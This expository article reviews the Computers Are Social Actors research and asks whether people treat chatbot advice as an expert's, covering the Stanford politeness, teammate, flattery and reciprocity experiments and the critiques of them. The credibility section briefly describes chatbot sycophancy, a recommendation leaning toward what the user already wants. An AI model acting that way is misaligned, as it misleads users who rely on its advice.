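# Computers as Social Actors, and Whether People Treat AI Advice as an Expert's

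## What the paradigm claims, and what it would mean to treat AI as an expert

The Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) paradigm in communication research holds that people apply to computers the social rules they use with one another, even while knowing that a computer has no feelings or intentions. Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University developed it in the early 1990s, when the computers were desktop machines. Researchers now use it to explain how people respond to chatbots, including when they ask for advice. For example, a person with a job offer types the details into a chatbot and asks whether to accept. The chatbot recommends accepting and gives reasons, among them better pay and a commute that looks manageable. Such requests are ordinary. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an analysis of conversations with the company's chatbot, gives "whether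 to take the job" as its first example. The person might treat the reply much like a career counselor's opinion, or more like the output of a mortgage calculator.

### The claim

Nass (1992) already called the idea a new paradigm in *Computers Are Social Actors*, a talk at a Stanford seminar. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) worded it most carefully in *Can computers be teammates?*, where they wrote that experimenters can induce people to "behave as if computers warranted human treatment", even though those people know the machines do not warrant it.

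The claim that experimenters can *induce* the behavior is about what happens when a machine has the right features, so it isn't refuted if people don't greet a spreadsheet. *As if* limits the claim to how people act, since nobody in the account mistakes the machine for a person. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass add that people respond this way while thinking it unreasonable, and don't believe that the description fits them. In 1992 Nass described the behavior as anthropomorphism, but by 1996 Reeves and Nass defined anthropomorphism as the mistaken belief that an object is human, called it rare, and denied that it had much to do with their results.

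So a chatbot user who insists "I know it's only software" has not contradicted the claim. This makes CASA hard to refute with interviews, and Reeves and Nass accept that tests cannot rely on asking people. Researchers usually take an experiment on how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer, and see whether the same social rule holds. The best-known test used the rule that people judge someone's performance more kindly when that person is the one asking. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, point out that "CASA" names both the phenomenon and this way of studying it, and complain that CASA came without explicit propositions for others to test.

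CASA is the part of a broader thesis, the media equation, that concerns machines acting as partners in communication. Reeves and Nass put the thesis as "media equal real life", and it also covers pictures and places. It implies, for example, that something moving toward the viewer on a screen should hold attention as a real approaching object would. For AI advice, the most interesting claim Reeves and Nass make is that people can treat media as tools, but that doing so takes effort, is hard to keep up, and tends to fail when people are tired or busy. On that view, treating an AI like a mortgage calculator is difficult, and people fall back on responding to it socially.

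### Where the claim applies

Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, take two boundary conditions from the early papers. One is that an object must show enough social cues, features that people associate with other people, for someone to class it as worth a social response. Lombard and Xu repeat Nass's list of such cues: language, voice, a face, displays of emotion, interactivity, apparent attention to the user, and a role that people normally fill. Nobody has established how many cues are enough, though Gambino and colleagues suggest that googly eyes on a stapler are too few. They doubt that a universal threshold exists, because perceptions vary with the person and the situation.

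Lombard and Xu hold that responsiveness should be enough by itself to set off a social response, and a chatbot that answers each typed message in turn is very responsive. The case is still not obvious, because a typed conversation has no face, gaze, gesture or human-sounding voice, which they count as primary cues, sufficient on their own. They rank language as secondary because its effect depends on the wording.

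The remaining condition is that the user sees the machine as the source of a message rather than a channel for it. A phone that carries a friend's opinion about the job offer is a channel, so people attribute the opinion to the friend. A chatbot that composes a recommendation can seem like the source, though some users may think of the company behind it instead. Researchers use the term *source orientation* for whom the user believes is communicating.

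The phrase "social actor" also has a sociological sense, which is easy to confuse with Nass's. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) applies it in this sense to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because their outputs shape what people do and what happens to groups. That could be true even if every user treated the chatbot as an appliance, whereas CASA is a claim about how users treat computers.

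### Advice, judgment and tool output

*Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) defines advice as communication about a future action, made with actual or apparent intent to guide that action, in a setting where someone faces a decision. Because apparent intent is enough, a machine can give advice whether or not machines have intentions. The advisor also need not know more than the person advised, so a friend with no expertise can give advice. The paper uses "AI advisor" only for systems that leave the decision to the human, not for software that acts on its own.

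Baines and colleagues use the same definition to separate chatbots from search engines. Someone who enters a job title and the word "salary" into a traditional search engine gets a list of links. This is not AI advice under their definition, because search engines were designed to organize information and make it accessible, not to advise on a decision. Chatbot-style search could count, since tailored advice is part of its purpose. This test depends on the designers' intent. The user's attitude matters more to the question of how people *treat* AI, and it can differ from that intent. A user can read the top search result as a recommendation, or use a chatbot as a quicker way to find a salary table. "Tool output" therefore means a result that the user treats as a reading from an instrument, whatever produced it.

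A judgment is a recommendation or evaluation about what to think or do when nobody can simply look up the answer. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) use the wording of requests to distinguish those for an interpretation, decision or verdict from those for material that helps users reach their own. "Make a plan for what I should do this evening" is a request for a decision, while asking for some options is not. In the job offer example, "Should I accept?" is a request for a judgment, while "What do people usually weigh when they compare two offers?" is a request for material. Judgments can also concern beliefs alone. Whether a manager was unfair to criticize someone is a judgment, but an answer to it guides no action and so is not yet advice. Anthropic makes a similar distinction when it counts "Should I…?" questions as personal guidance and excludes requests for objective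 information.

The wording of a request only partly reveals the attitude behind it. Cheng and colleagues discuss an old use of oracles and coin flips in which the answer hardly matters, because people learn from their own relief or disappointment on hearing it. Someone can ask a chatbot "Should I take the job?" for the same reason, with no intention of following its answer.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

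Much of the research on AI advice asks people how credible they find it. In *Credibility and Computing Technology*, Tseng and Fogg (1999) define credibility as believability, which they treat as something people perceive in a source rather than a property of the source. Like most scholars of the subject, they divide it into perceived expertise (knowledge, experience and competence) and perceived trustworthiness (being well-intentioned, truthful and unbiased).

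Two of their examples show that a source can have one part without the other. A spell-checker that flags correct words lacks expertise, but nobody suspects it of a motive. A travelers' information kiosk that lists only the restaurants paying its owner may have every address and opening hour right, but a traveler who learns of the arrangement will still discount its recommendations. In the job case, a chatbot could resemble the kiosk if its figures on pay were excellent but its recommendation leaned toward whatever the person already seemed to want, a tendency known as sycophancy. The person could then sensibly rely on the figures and ignore the recommendation, but a single question about "trust in AI" would not distinguish the two.

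Tseng and Fogg also note that people sometimes do not assess credibility at all. People who use a pocket calculator, for example, do not normally consider that it might be biased or incompetent. People can therefore rely completely on a source without having any opinion of it.

### Three readings of "treating AI as an expert"

One way to treat an AI as an expert would be to follow the social script for experts. A social script is learned knowledge of how a familiar situation goes. *Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025), a Leiden doctoral thesis on the authority of digital technology, gives the example of a restaurant, where people find a table, read the menu, signal the waiter and order. There are also scripts for dealing with authority. People recognize an authority by titles, badges and ways of speaking, and slip into an accepting, deferential role without much thought. *Machines and Mindlessness*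 (Nass and Moon, 2000) describes people as applying social rules to computers mindlessly, that is, without attending to the facts that make those rules inappropriate. If the person with the job offer were following an expert script, they would lay out their situation as a client does, answer follow-up questions dutifully, expect to be guided, and voice any disagreement gently. Changing the AI's title from "assistant" to "senior career consultant" would make them more compliant even if they knew the title meant nothing, though they would probably deny this if asked afterwards.

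This reading is the closest to CASA, but it does not follow from CASA. Nass and colleagues mentioned coaches, cooperative partners and secretaries among the roles that computers had begun to take on by 1996. People are polite to secretaries but routinely overrule them. Someone who says "please" to a chatbot and then ignores its recommendation may likewise be following a social script, but not the one for experts. Evidence that people treat chatbots socially is therefore not enough to show that they treat them as experts.

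A person may *believe on evidence that the system is competent*, such as a good record on earlier questions or published tests, and defer to it, if at all, for that reason. The belief can be wrong, but it depends on the evidence. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) distinguishes an expert from an epistemic authority. An expert meets an absolute standard by knowing more about a field than most people in the community, while an epistemic authority need only be substantially better placed than a particular person on a particular matter. A chatbot might therefore be an authority on employment contracts for a school-leaver but not for an employment lawyer.

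Philosophers disagree about how much someone who holds such a belief should defer. On one view, preemptionism, the authority's word replaces a person's own reasons, because if a source reliably does better than you do, mixing in your own reasoning will on average make the result worse. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) uses patients and clinicians to illustrate the trust involved. Lange prefers to count the output as one strong reason among others. On his view, the user should defer by default but hold back when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, when the system shows bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account. The last exception matters most for the job offer, because the chatbot has no access to the interview. If the future boss was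 curt and evasive, the applicant knows something important that the recommendation leaves out.

A person using the system as an instrument asks it to compare take-home pay after commuting costs, changes an assumption, runs it again, and copies the useful line into their list of pros and cons. They may word the question three ways to see whether the answer holds steady. They have no reason to soften a disagreement, and they can discard the output without feeling that they have slighted anyone. They may also have firm views about the system's accuracy, as an engineer does about an oscilloscope's, but they decide what the output means and what to do about it.

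### Why heavy reliance does not settle the matter

Suppose the applicant planned to ask for a salary of $60,000, the chatbot suggested $70,000, and they asked for $68,000. They moved 80% of the way toward the advice, a share that researchers call the *weight of advice*. It would be the same whether they deferred to the chatbot's consultant-like manner, had checked its earlier estimates and found them good, or treated the number like a tax calculator's result. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes users' stances toward AI as ranging from instrumental reliance to near-total deference. This is fair as a rough description, but it combines how much people rely on AI and why they do so into a single scale. Someone who enters a calculator's result unchecked relies on it entirely without deferring to anyone.

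What would tell the readings apart is how reliance changes when something else does. One would expect roughly the following.

| Change in the situation | Expert script | Belief from evidence | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gets a specialist title; its advice stays the same | Reliance rises | Reliance rises only if the title says something about competence | Little change |
| The person finds errors in earlier answers | Reliance holds until the failures are hard to miss | Reliance drops for questions of that kind | The person checks the inputs or changes tools |
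| The person knows a relevant fact that the chatbot lacks | The person sets the fact aside, or raises it hesitantly | The person gives the fact its own weight | The person adds the fact and runs the question again |

Even these contrasts are imperfect. A specialist title can trigger a social script, but it can also be accurate information, since developers do build systems for particular fields. If an experiment finds that adding the title increases reliance, it does not show which of these explains the increase unless participants had good reason to think the title was empty. Preemptionists who have concluded from a long record that the system does better than they do are even harder to distinguish from people following a script, because both set aside their own knowledge. Only their different histories with the system, or their responses to a run of bad advice, would distinguish them.

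Deference is also hard to measure in decisions like the job offer. In coding or factual questions, researchers can plant wrong answers and count how often people follow them. Cheng and colleagues observe that subjective personal questions have no agreed wrong answer to plant, and that conversation records often do not show whether the person acted on the reply. Even if the applicant accepts the job, they may have wanted it already rather than deferred to the chatbot.

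## The Stanford laboratory experiments of the 1990s

Nass and his colleagues could not rely on asking people, so they divided participants into groups whose sessions differed in one detail and compared the results. They chose a detail that would matter if the computer were a person but should not matter if it were an appliance. Most of the early evidence for CASA comes from experiments of this kind.

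### The recipe

Reeves and Nass set out the method in seven steps, admitting to some "simplifying overstatement". The researcher picks a finding about how people treat each other and looks up the sentence that summarizes it, such as the rule that people like praise even when they haven't earned it. They then replace the word for one of the people with "computer", which turns the rule into a prediction that people will like computers that flatter them. They make the same substitution in the original experiment's method, so if a tutor praised students in the original, a computer tutor does it in the new one. Finally, they run the experiment, analyze the data by the standards of the original, and draw implications for designers and for theory.

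Borrowing in this way limits the researcher's freedom, since both the prediction and the procedure come from someone else. But none of the seven steps requires a group of participants who work with a human, so the comparison with human partners relies on whatever results earlier psychologists published.

Besides following these steps, the Stanford group gave the machine as few social cues as possible. Nass told the Stanford University News Service that the question to ask was "how pathetic can the machine be and still fool a human?" People might be polite to a talking face on a screen because it is so lifelike that they forget what it is, but that can't explain politeness to a few lines of black-and-white text. Some cues always remained, because even the plainest of these computers used sentences, responded to what the user did, and took on a role, such as tutor, that people normally fill.

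### The politeness experiment

Reeves and Nass introduce the rule behind their best-known experiment with the example of Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask people "How am I doing?" Most people who meet the mayor will tell him he is doing fine, but if a newspaper pollster calls them that evening, some will complain. The mayor should therefore hear better and more uniform reviews than the pollster does. The researchers took a smaller spread of answers as a sign of politeness because it suggested that people were giving the same polite answer instead of their differing opinions.

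Heyselaar, who reran the experiment in 2022 and found no sign of politeness, describes the sessions in detail in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023). Each student began with a tutoring session. The computer displayed 20 facts about American culture, for example that 43% of American teenagers kiss on the first date, and after each one the student rated how much they already knew about it on a three-point scale. The experimenter had said that the computer would pick facts from a stock of 1,000 to suit each student's knowledge, but everyone saw the same 20 in the same order. The cover story was meant to make students feel they were interacting with the computer and not just reading from it.

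The students then took a multiple-choice test of 12 questions, one of which asked what percentage of Americans marry their high school prom date. The experimenter again said that the questions came at random from a large pool, but everyone got the same ones, as before. The students wrongly believed that each question had a correct answer.

In the scoring session, the computer went through the test one question at a time and commented on its own teaching. It told every student that they had answered the same eight questions correctly. After a question about teenagers and rock music, the text on the screen said that the computer had supplied very useful facts and that "this computer performed extremely well". The praise made the polite answer obvious, because a student who then gave the computer poor marks would be contradicting it. Otherwise the researchers kept the text as impersonal as they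 could. The computer never called itself "I", used the student's name or mentioned feelings.

Finally, the students rated the tutoring and scoring sessions on a nine-point scale against a list of adjectives, including *competent*, *helpful*, *fair* and *warm*. The groups differed only in how they gave these ratings. In the version that Nass and colleagues published in *Are people polite to computers?* (1999), ten of the 30 Stanford undergraduates gave their ratings on the computer they had been using, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper.

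The combined rating averaged 5.6 among students who answered on the same computer and 4.5 among those who answered on the other one. The spread of answers, averaged over the adjectives, was 2.0 on the same computer and 2.5 on the other. Both differences were statistically significant and in the direction the mayor's case would suggest. Ratings on paper were also less favorable and more varied than those on the same computer, but Heyselaar notes that the original researchers conceded that the switch from screen to paper might explain that difference by itself.

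Reeves and Nass give a somewhat different account in their book. They describe a first experiment with 22 people in two groups, with the other computer across the room. The same-computer group gave higher ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives. They then describe a separate experiment with paper questionnaires. Either these were different runs or the book's account is simplified, but the pattern is the same in both accounts.

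Nass and colleagues also ran a version with 30 people in which the computer spoke. Some participants heard the tutor's voice ask for the ratings on the same computer, others heard a different voice on a different computer, and the rest used paper. The politeness effect appeared again, but it was no larger than with text. Reeves and Nass took this to mean that people need very little prompting to respond socially. The result seems inconsistent with Lombard and Xu's later ranking, in which a human-sounding voice is a primary cue and language a secondary one, though groups this small could easily miss a moderate difference between voice and text.

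Ten people per group is also very few for the main result. With groups that small, a difference must be nearly one standard deviation to pass the usual test of significance. Nass and colleagues reported a difference of about one and a half standard deviations, which is extremely large for an effect of changing seats. When only large differences can pass the test, those that do tend to overstate the true effect. Heyselaar calculated that an experiment would need 64 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

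The result about spread is weaker than it looks because the researchers treated each adjective as a separate observation, even though all the ratings in a group came from the same ten people. One unusually harsh student could widen the spread on many adjectives at once. Agreement among the ratings may also have a cause other than politeness. Students who stayed at the first computer were still looking at the screen that had just displayed its favorable assessment of its own performance, which may have raised their ratings and made them more alike. Students who went to another room no longer had that reminder. The paper questionnaire does not rule this out, because it also drew students' attention away from the screen.

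### Praise from the same voice or another

The earliest CASA experiments examined a related rule of etiquette, that people think better of praise when it comes from somebody else. A computer with a recorded voice tutored each participant, and then either the same voice or a different one evaluated the tutor's performance. In *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), Nass and colleagues reported that computer-literate people found praise of another more valid and friendlier than self-praise, and criticism of another less friendly than self-criticism. Ethopoeia was their word for responding to a thing as if it were human while knowing that it is not. The abstract of Nass's 1992 talk reverses the rule about criticism, presumably by mistake.

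People therefore treated two voices as two parties, even though both came from computers. The Stanford News Service reported that participants disliked and distrusted a computer more when it praised itself in its own voice. They found a second voice "smarter but less friendly" when it criticized the tutor than when it praised it. *Machines, Social Attributions, and Ethopoeia* (1994), by Nass and colleagues, again compared how people assess computers after self-evaluations and after evaluations by another, and concluded that people apply "inappropriate social rules" to machines.

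The voice experiments varied the source of the praise and found that self-praise hurt a computer's ratings. The politeness experiment does not contradict this, although its computer praised itself lavishly and got good ratings. Every participant saw the self-praise, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped or hurt. It shows only that people rated the computer more kindly when they answered on it than when they answered elsewhere.

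The finding about criticism bears more directly on expertise. Participants judged a voice more intelligent merely because it found fault, as people also do with human reviewers. Still, calling it "inappropriate" to trust a separate voice's praise over a program's praise of itself assumes that a sensible person would ignore who is speaking. A participant could reasonably suppose that the separate voice belonged to a separate program with its own way of scoring, in which case its praise would carry more information.

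### Computers as teammates

The experiment on teams by Nass and colleagues is the most relevant of these to the question of advice, because it measured whether people changed their answers. Fifty-six undergraduates worked on the Desert Survival Problem, a standard exercise in which people rank items such as a flashlight, a compass and a parachute by how useful they would be to someone stranded in a desert. Each student ranked 12 items, discussed them with a computer through typed messages, and then ranked them again.

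The program based its ranking on the student's own, so that the two differed to the same degree for everyone. If a student put an item second, for example, the program put it fifth. The computer's comments on the items were also the same for everyone, such as the remark that a flashlight is the only reliable way to signal after dark. The researchers told the students that the computer did not necessarily have all the information the task required, so they could rely on it as much as they saw fit.

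The experiment varied two things that psychologists had found make people feel part of a team, a shared label and a shared outcome, with 14 students in each of the four combinations. The researchers told half of the students that they belonged to the "blue team" and would work with the "blue computer", and the other half that they were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". They also told half of the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that the researchers would evaluate them on their own work alone.

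Shared fate affected everything the researchers measured. Students who expected a joint evaluation felt more like part of a team, saw the computer as more similar to themselves, thought its information was better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to its ranking. The label had no detectable effect. The results were reported as F-values, which compare the differences between groups with the variation within them and are usually around 1 when groups differ only by chance. For movement toward the computer's ranking, the F-value was 10.80 for shared fate and 0.23 for the label. The label's F-value was also below 1 on every other measure.

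Nass and colleagues concluded that people readily team up with computers, but by the standard of the recipe, half of the experiment failed. In studies with human groups, people wearing a team badge in a room with the team's name on it had been more swayed by messages from teammates. The researchers considered their own labeling considerably stronger than that in many of those studies, yet it had no effect. They suggested that a label might work only if it makes people feel they depend on each other, and that it might also have failed with human partners once the students knew they would be evaluated separately. That could be true, but the experiment included no human partners to test it.

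Making a student's evaluation depend on the computer's performance had an effect, but that effect also has a non-social explanation. The student had a practical reason to read the computer's arguments carefully and look for common ground, just as a student would take more care over a calculator's output if a grade depended on it. The ratings of similarity and friendliness are harder to explain this way, so they are better evidence for a social response.

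### Flattery and personality

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task and gave them one of three kinds of feedback. Some received praise they believed reflected their work. Others received what the researchers called flattery, equally positive comments they knew were unrelated to their performance. The rest received generic feedback. Those who were flattered felt better than those who received generic feedback, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. They responded similarly to those who received sincere praise.

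The result is impressive because the participants knew that the compliments were empty and responded to them anyway, which is the combination of knowledge and behavior that CASA describes. It is also relevant to the worry about sycophancy in chatbots, since it suggests that telling people about the flattery may not protect them from it. The claim that flattery works as well as sincere praise is less secure, because with about 14 people per group, the experiment could have missed a sizable difference between the two. The experiment established that people like a flatterer and feel better about themselves, but not that they trust a flatterer's advice.

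Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, tested the rule that people prefer company similar to themselves. They used a personality test to classify 48 people as dominant or submissive, then paired each at random with a dominant or submissive computer, with 12 people in each combination. The dominant computer made assertions and gave commands, displayed high confidence in its statements, and always went first. The submissive one asked questions and made suggestions, displayed low confidence, and always went second. Both computers gave the same information, and all their responses were written in advance.

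People recognized the two personalities and preferred the one that matched their own. They rated a matching computer as warmer and more competent, found working with it more satisfying, and were more satisfied with their own performance. The effect was stronger for competence (F = 11.60) than for warmth (F = 4.28).

Participants as a whole did not rate the dominant computer as more competent, even though a confident style is one of the things that make a person sound like an expert. With only 48 people, the experiment may have been too small to reveal such an effect. Dominant participants were more impressed by the confident computer, while submissive participants were more impressed by the diffident one. If that result is right, no single manner makes a machine sound expert to everybody. The result also casts some doubt on what a "competence" rating measures, because the computers offered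 the same information and differed only in how they phrased it. People may have liked a computer that talked as they did and therefore rated it higher on everything else.

### Returning a favor

Most of these experiments relied on questionnaire answers. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, set out to show that people would also do something for a computer. They recruited 76 people for what looked like two unrelated tasks. In the first, a computer ran what appeared to be a web search, which gave half the participants very useful results and the others mediocre ones. In the second, a computer asked for help building a color palette to match human perception, and participants could compare as many or as few colors as they liked. Half did this on the computer that had run the search and half on an identical one.

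People who had received useful results made an average of 11.0 comparisons when they helped the computer that had provided them and 5.9 when they helped a different one. Those who helped the same computer also spent longer on the task, 104 seconds compared with 60, and made fewer mistakes. People who had received mediocre results made more mistakes when they helped the computer that had provided those results than when they helped a different one, which Fogg and Nass interpreted as retaliation. The paper's test statistics are too large for the significance levels printed beside them and may be mislabeled, so the averages are safer to rely on.

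A doubling of unpaid work is unlikely to be a quirk of a rating scale, but people may put effort into a task for reasons other than returning a favor. Someone who has just seen a computer perform well may think its color project is more likely to be worthwhile, and reasonably spend more time on it than on a request from an unfamiliar machine. After a disappointing search, the project may seem like a waste of time. This explanation doesn't depend on gratitude, though it does assume, a little oddly, that people think identical machines differ in quality.

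In his lecture slides *Social Aspects of Human-Technology Interaction*, Nass describes a repeat of the experiment in Japan. People's attitudes followed the American pattern, but they worked as hard for the other computer as for the one that had helped them. Nass reasoned that people in a more collectivist culture might return a favor to the helper's group, which for a computer might be its brand. A further experiment tested this explanation by comparing work on one computer, on two of the same brand, and on two of different brands. Nass took the results to show that a computer can belong to a group marked by its brand. However, this explanation means that researchers can use reciprocity to predict opposite results for the same two machines, depending on what they believe about the participants' culture.

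### What the designs can and cannot show

The main strength of this work is random assignment. If the groups differ only in which computer asks for the ratings, the difference in ratings must come from that change or from something that accompanies it, not from one group having more polite people. The experimenters also recruited people who used computers regularly, so ignorance of what a computer is cannot explain much of the difference.

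The samples are a more serious limitation than the choice of machines. In the experiments with known group sizes, the main comparisons had between 10 and 28 people in each group, and the participants, where described, were mostly American undergraduates. Reeves and Nass wrote that the effects held for every group they had tested, including children, business people and technology experts, but Nass's own slides list "U.S. only" among the deficiencies of the media equation. The slides also list the gap between attitudes and behaviors, which is wide in the politeness experiment. Participants had to say how *warm* or *friendly* a text-only quiz program was, and these words hardly have an ordinary meaning when applied to such a program. Anyone who takes the questionnaire seriously has to think of the computer in partly social terms to answer it.

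The lack of a human partner most weakens the claim that people treat media *just like* people. Suppose students would have raised their rating of a human tutor by three points to spare the tutor's feelings, but raised the computer's by only one. Under the recipe, this would count as a success because the result goes in the same direction as the human finding, even though the effect is only a third as large. Without a human partner for comparison, an experiment can show that a social rule has some influence on how people treat computers, but not whether that influence is as strong as it is with people.

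### Dourish's objection

Paul Dourish, a researcher at Apple, accepted the results when he reviewed *The Media Equation* but denied that they justified its conclusion. He found the social rules too broad to support it. Reeves and Nass took the rules from social psychology, not from sociology or anthropology, and left it unclear what counts as "flattery", "expertise" or even "people". Without a precise rule for how people treat each other, it is hard to say what has been learned when they behave similarly toward a television.

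Dourish also doubted that a laboratory is a good place to study social life. He pointed to Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks to a stranger because a scientist was running the session. He thought the relationship between experimenter and participant could outweigh whatever the experiment is meant to study.

Dourish objected mainly to how Reeves and Nass interpreted their findings. He thought they confused having social significance with being treated as a person. Someone who throws a newspaper across the room after reading an infuriating article is not treating the newspaper as a social actor, and someone who checks whether a colleague's office door is open before dropping in is not being sociable to the door. Dourish also thought they underestimated their participants by picturing them as mechanical followers of rules. For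 example, when participants who watched "specialist" televisions turned out to have had specialist networks in mind, Reeves and Nass simply decided that the network was the medium. Dourish thought the viewers might be using what they knew about how broadcasters produce the news.

Reeves and Nass's best defense is their comparison of groups. Everyone in the politeness experiment dealt with the same experimenters in the same kind of laboratory, received the same facts and read the same praise. The strangeness of the setting might limit how far the result applies elsewhere, but it can't easily explain why one group gave higher ratings than the other. Reeves and Nass also report that participants didn't guess that the study was about politeness or the number of computers, so they were probably not trying to please the experimenters. The participants had used computers daily, and some wrote their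 own programs. Reeves and Nass reject the suggestion that participants were being polite to the programmer, but this disagreement is as much about theory as about the data.

This answers the complaint about laboratories fairly well. It does much less to answer the complaint about interpretation, because a clean comparison shows that changing the computer changed the ratings, but not why. Reeves and Nass attribute the change to politeness. When they explained their prediction to the participants afterwards, every one of them denied having been polite and said they would never be polite to a computer. Reeves and Nass concluded that the politeness must have been unconscious. Dourish's argument gives some reason to take the denials more seriously. If intelligent people who understand computers all reject a description of what they did, the description may be wrong.

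Reeves and Nass had advised Microsoft, and they were proud to see their work reflected in software such as Bob, an interface that Dourish says most people took as an insult to their intelligence. He thought this was to be expected from a theory that makes people out to be simple. But Reeves and Nass also hold that when a machine breaks a social rule, people take offense as they would at a rude person, and talking down to someone is rude. On their account, users who hated Bob were responding to it socially, just as users who liked it would have been. Apart from indifference, it is hard to think of a reaction to Bob that would have counted against their theory.

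## Theories of the social response and what each predicts for AI advice

Reeves and Nass could call the reaction to Microsoft Bob social whether people loved it or hated it, so neither reaction could be evidence against their theory. To avoid this problem, a theory has to explain why people respond socially in a way that also predicts when they won't. Researchers have proposed several such explanations since the 1990s. These give mostly the same account of what happened in the desktop experiments, but they make different predictions about what happens when someone asks a chatbot whether to take a job.

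### Old brains

Reeves and Nass explain the media equation by evolution. For nearly all of the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, they argue, anything that acted socially was a person, and anything that seemed to be coming closer really was. It therefore made sense to respond at once to whatever seemed real, and people still do so in front of a screen. They can override the response, as a frightened viewer does by repeating "it's only a movie", but the fear comes first, and overriding it makes the plot hard to follow. Reeves and Nass think that people who are unsure whether a thing is human make the "conservative error" of treating it as human.

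Reeves and Nass illustrate this with a story about a congressional hearing on television violence, where the entertainer Shari Lewis had her hand puppet, Lamb Chop, make a statement. A senator then asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop, and none of the senators laughed right away. Reeves and Nass conclude that a puppet is a natural conversational partner, and that people talking to one find it hard to think of it as anything else. But adults also play along with puppets on purpose, and the senator may have been doing that.

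The evolutionary account explains how people who wrote their own programs could be polite to a computer, and why a few lines of text were enough to prompt a social response. Its premise that our ancestors had no need to tell one kind of social partner from another is too strong, because people have lived for thousands of years with dogs, which are sociable but not human.

Reeves and Nass also claim that the brain has no switch for telling the real from the mediated. National Geographic's *Our brains react differently to artificial vs human intelligence* describes an experiment in which the researchers Ge and Han scanned students' brains while the students watched either a person or a computer try to deduce the color of a hat. The students' brains responded differently to the two, even though both solvers had the same information and needed the same logic. This seems to contradict Reeves and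 Nass, but it doesn't show that the automatic response is absent, because the students had to work out what the solver could deduce. That takes deliberate thought, and Reeves and Nass accept that people can distinguish machines from people when they think about it.

A bigger difficulty for the evolutionary account is that the human brain has hardly evolved since 1996. People should therefore be as polite to desktop computers now as they were then, but Heyselaar's failed replication suggests that they aren't. The account also fits advice poorly. An evolved response might make a face or a voice hard to ignore, but people have to learn how to behave with a career counselor.

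### Mindlessness and the case against anthropomorphism

Nass and Moon explain the social response mainly by learned habits. They took the idea of mindlessness from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who defined it as relying on past judgments while overlooking what is new in the present. In Langer's best-known experiment, from the 1970s, an experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the experimenter had only a few pages, an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", worked about as well as a real one. When there were many pages, the empty reason didn't help.

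On this view, a computer's language and turn-taking trigger a script for dealing with people. Nass and Moon apply the idea to gender stereotypes, habits such as politeness, and labels such as "specialist" on a television set. Because people learn these scripts, they can also have scripts for doctors and accountants, so the theory can explain deference to experts, which the old-brain account cannot. But the photocopier experiment suggests that people follow scripts less readily when more is at stake. People may accept a chatbot's restaurant suggestion because it comes with something that looks like a reason, while they have more cause to ask whether the reason is good when they are about to leave a job.

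Nass and Moon reject anthropomorphism as an explanation. They define it as a "thoughtful, sincere belief" that an object has human characteristics. Their participants denied that computers deserve social treatment, so they didn't hold this belief and it can't explain their behavior. Nass and Moon also reject the idea that people respond socially on purpose.

This counts against anthropomorphism as Nass and Moon define it, but their definition is narrow. Lombard and Xu cite a broader one: a tendency to attribute human motives or emotions to things, with or without reflection. In a study by Kim and Sundar, people denied treating an interactive website as humanlike but still attributed personal qualities to it. Lombard and Xu would call this *mindless anthropomorphism*, as opposed to the mindful kind that Nass and Moon meant. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to define anthropomorphism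 and partly about whether people respond automatically or after some thought.

The evidence is mixed on whether people respond socially to computers mindlessly or because they consciously see them as human. Lombard and Xu note that some people laughed when a robot greeted them, which suggests that they noticed something odd about it. *Deep mind in social responses to technologies* (Xu, Chen and Huang, 2022) reviews a study by Lee on flattery from computers that raised problems for both explanations. Flattery from a cartoon character was no more effective than flattery in plain text, though it should have been if people consciously saw the computer as human. Giving people more to think about at once made them more suspicious, though it should have made them easier to flatter if they were responding mindlessly. Less analytical people were more susceptible, as the mindlessness explanation would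 suggest, but being less analytical isn't the same as being mindless.

Xu and colleagues used a less direct method with 834 participants. They combined an experiment with multidimensional scaling, which maps things according to how different they seem to people. Researchers can then infer which features people go by without drawing attention to those features. The maps covered how much various technologies seemed like social beings and how trustworthy they seemed, and the results fitted the mindlessness explanation better than the mindfulness one. This is among the better evidence for Nass and Moon's theory, but the study measured impressions of technologies, and someone can find a device trustworthy without taking its advice on anything important.

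The two explanations predict different effects from warnings. If a user is mindlessly following a script, a timely reminder that the advisor is a program should interrupt the script, at least for a while. If the user sincerely believes that the program understands their situation, the reminder will have no effect unless it changes that belief.

### Who the user thinks is speaking

The Stanford participants may instead have been polite to the programmer. Reeves and Nass report that people often suggest this, saying they would be polite too, but to the person who wrote the software. Their first answer is that no participant reported having thought about the programmer. This answer is weak because Reeves and Nass set aside the same participants' denials that they had been polite. Their second argument is better. Participants who used two computers assumed that one person had programmed both,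 so if they were being polite to that person, it shouldn't have mattered which computer asked for the ratings.

Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people have the programmer in mind when they respond to a computer. In their first experiment, everyone had an identical interaction with a computer, but the researchers told one group that they were dealing with the computer and another that they were dealing with the software's programmers. If people think of the programmer anyway, both groups should respond alike, but their responses differed significantly. The second experiment replaced the programmer with a hypothetical "networker", to test whether people imagine somebody in another room, and again the responses differed. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer as an independent source.

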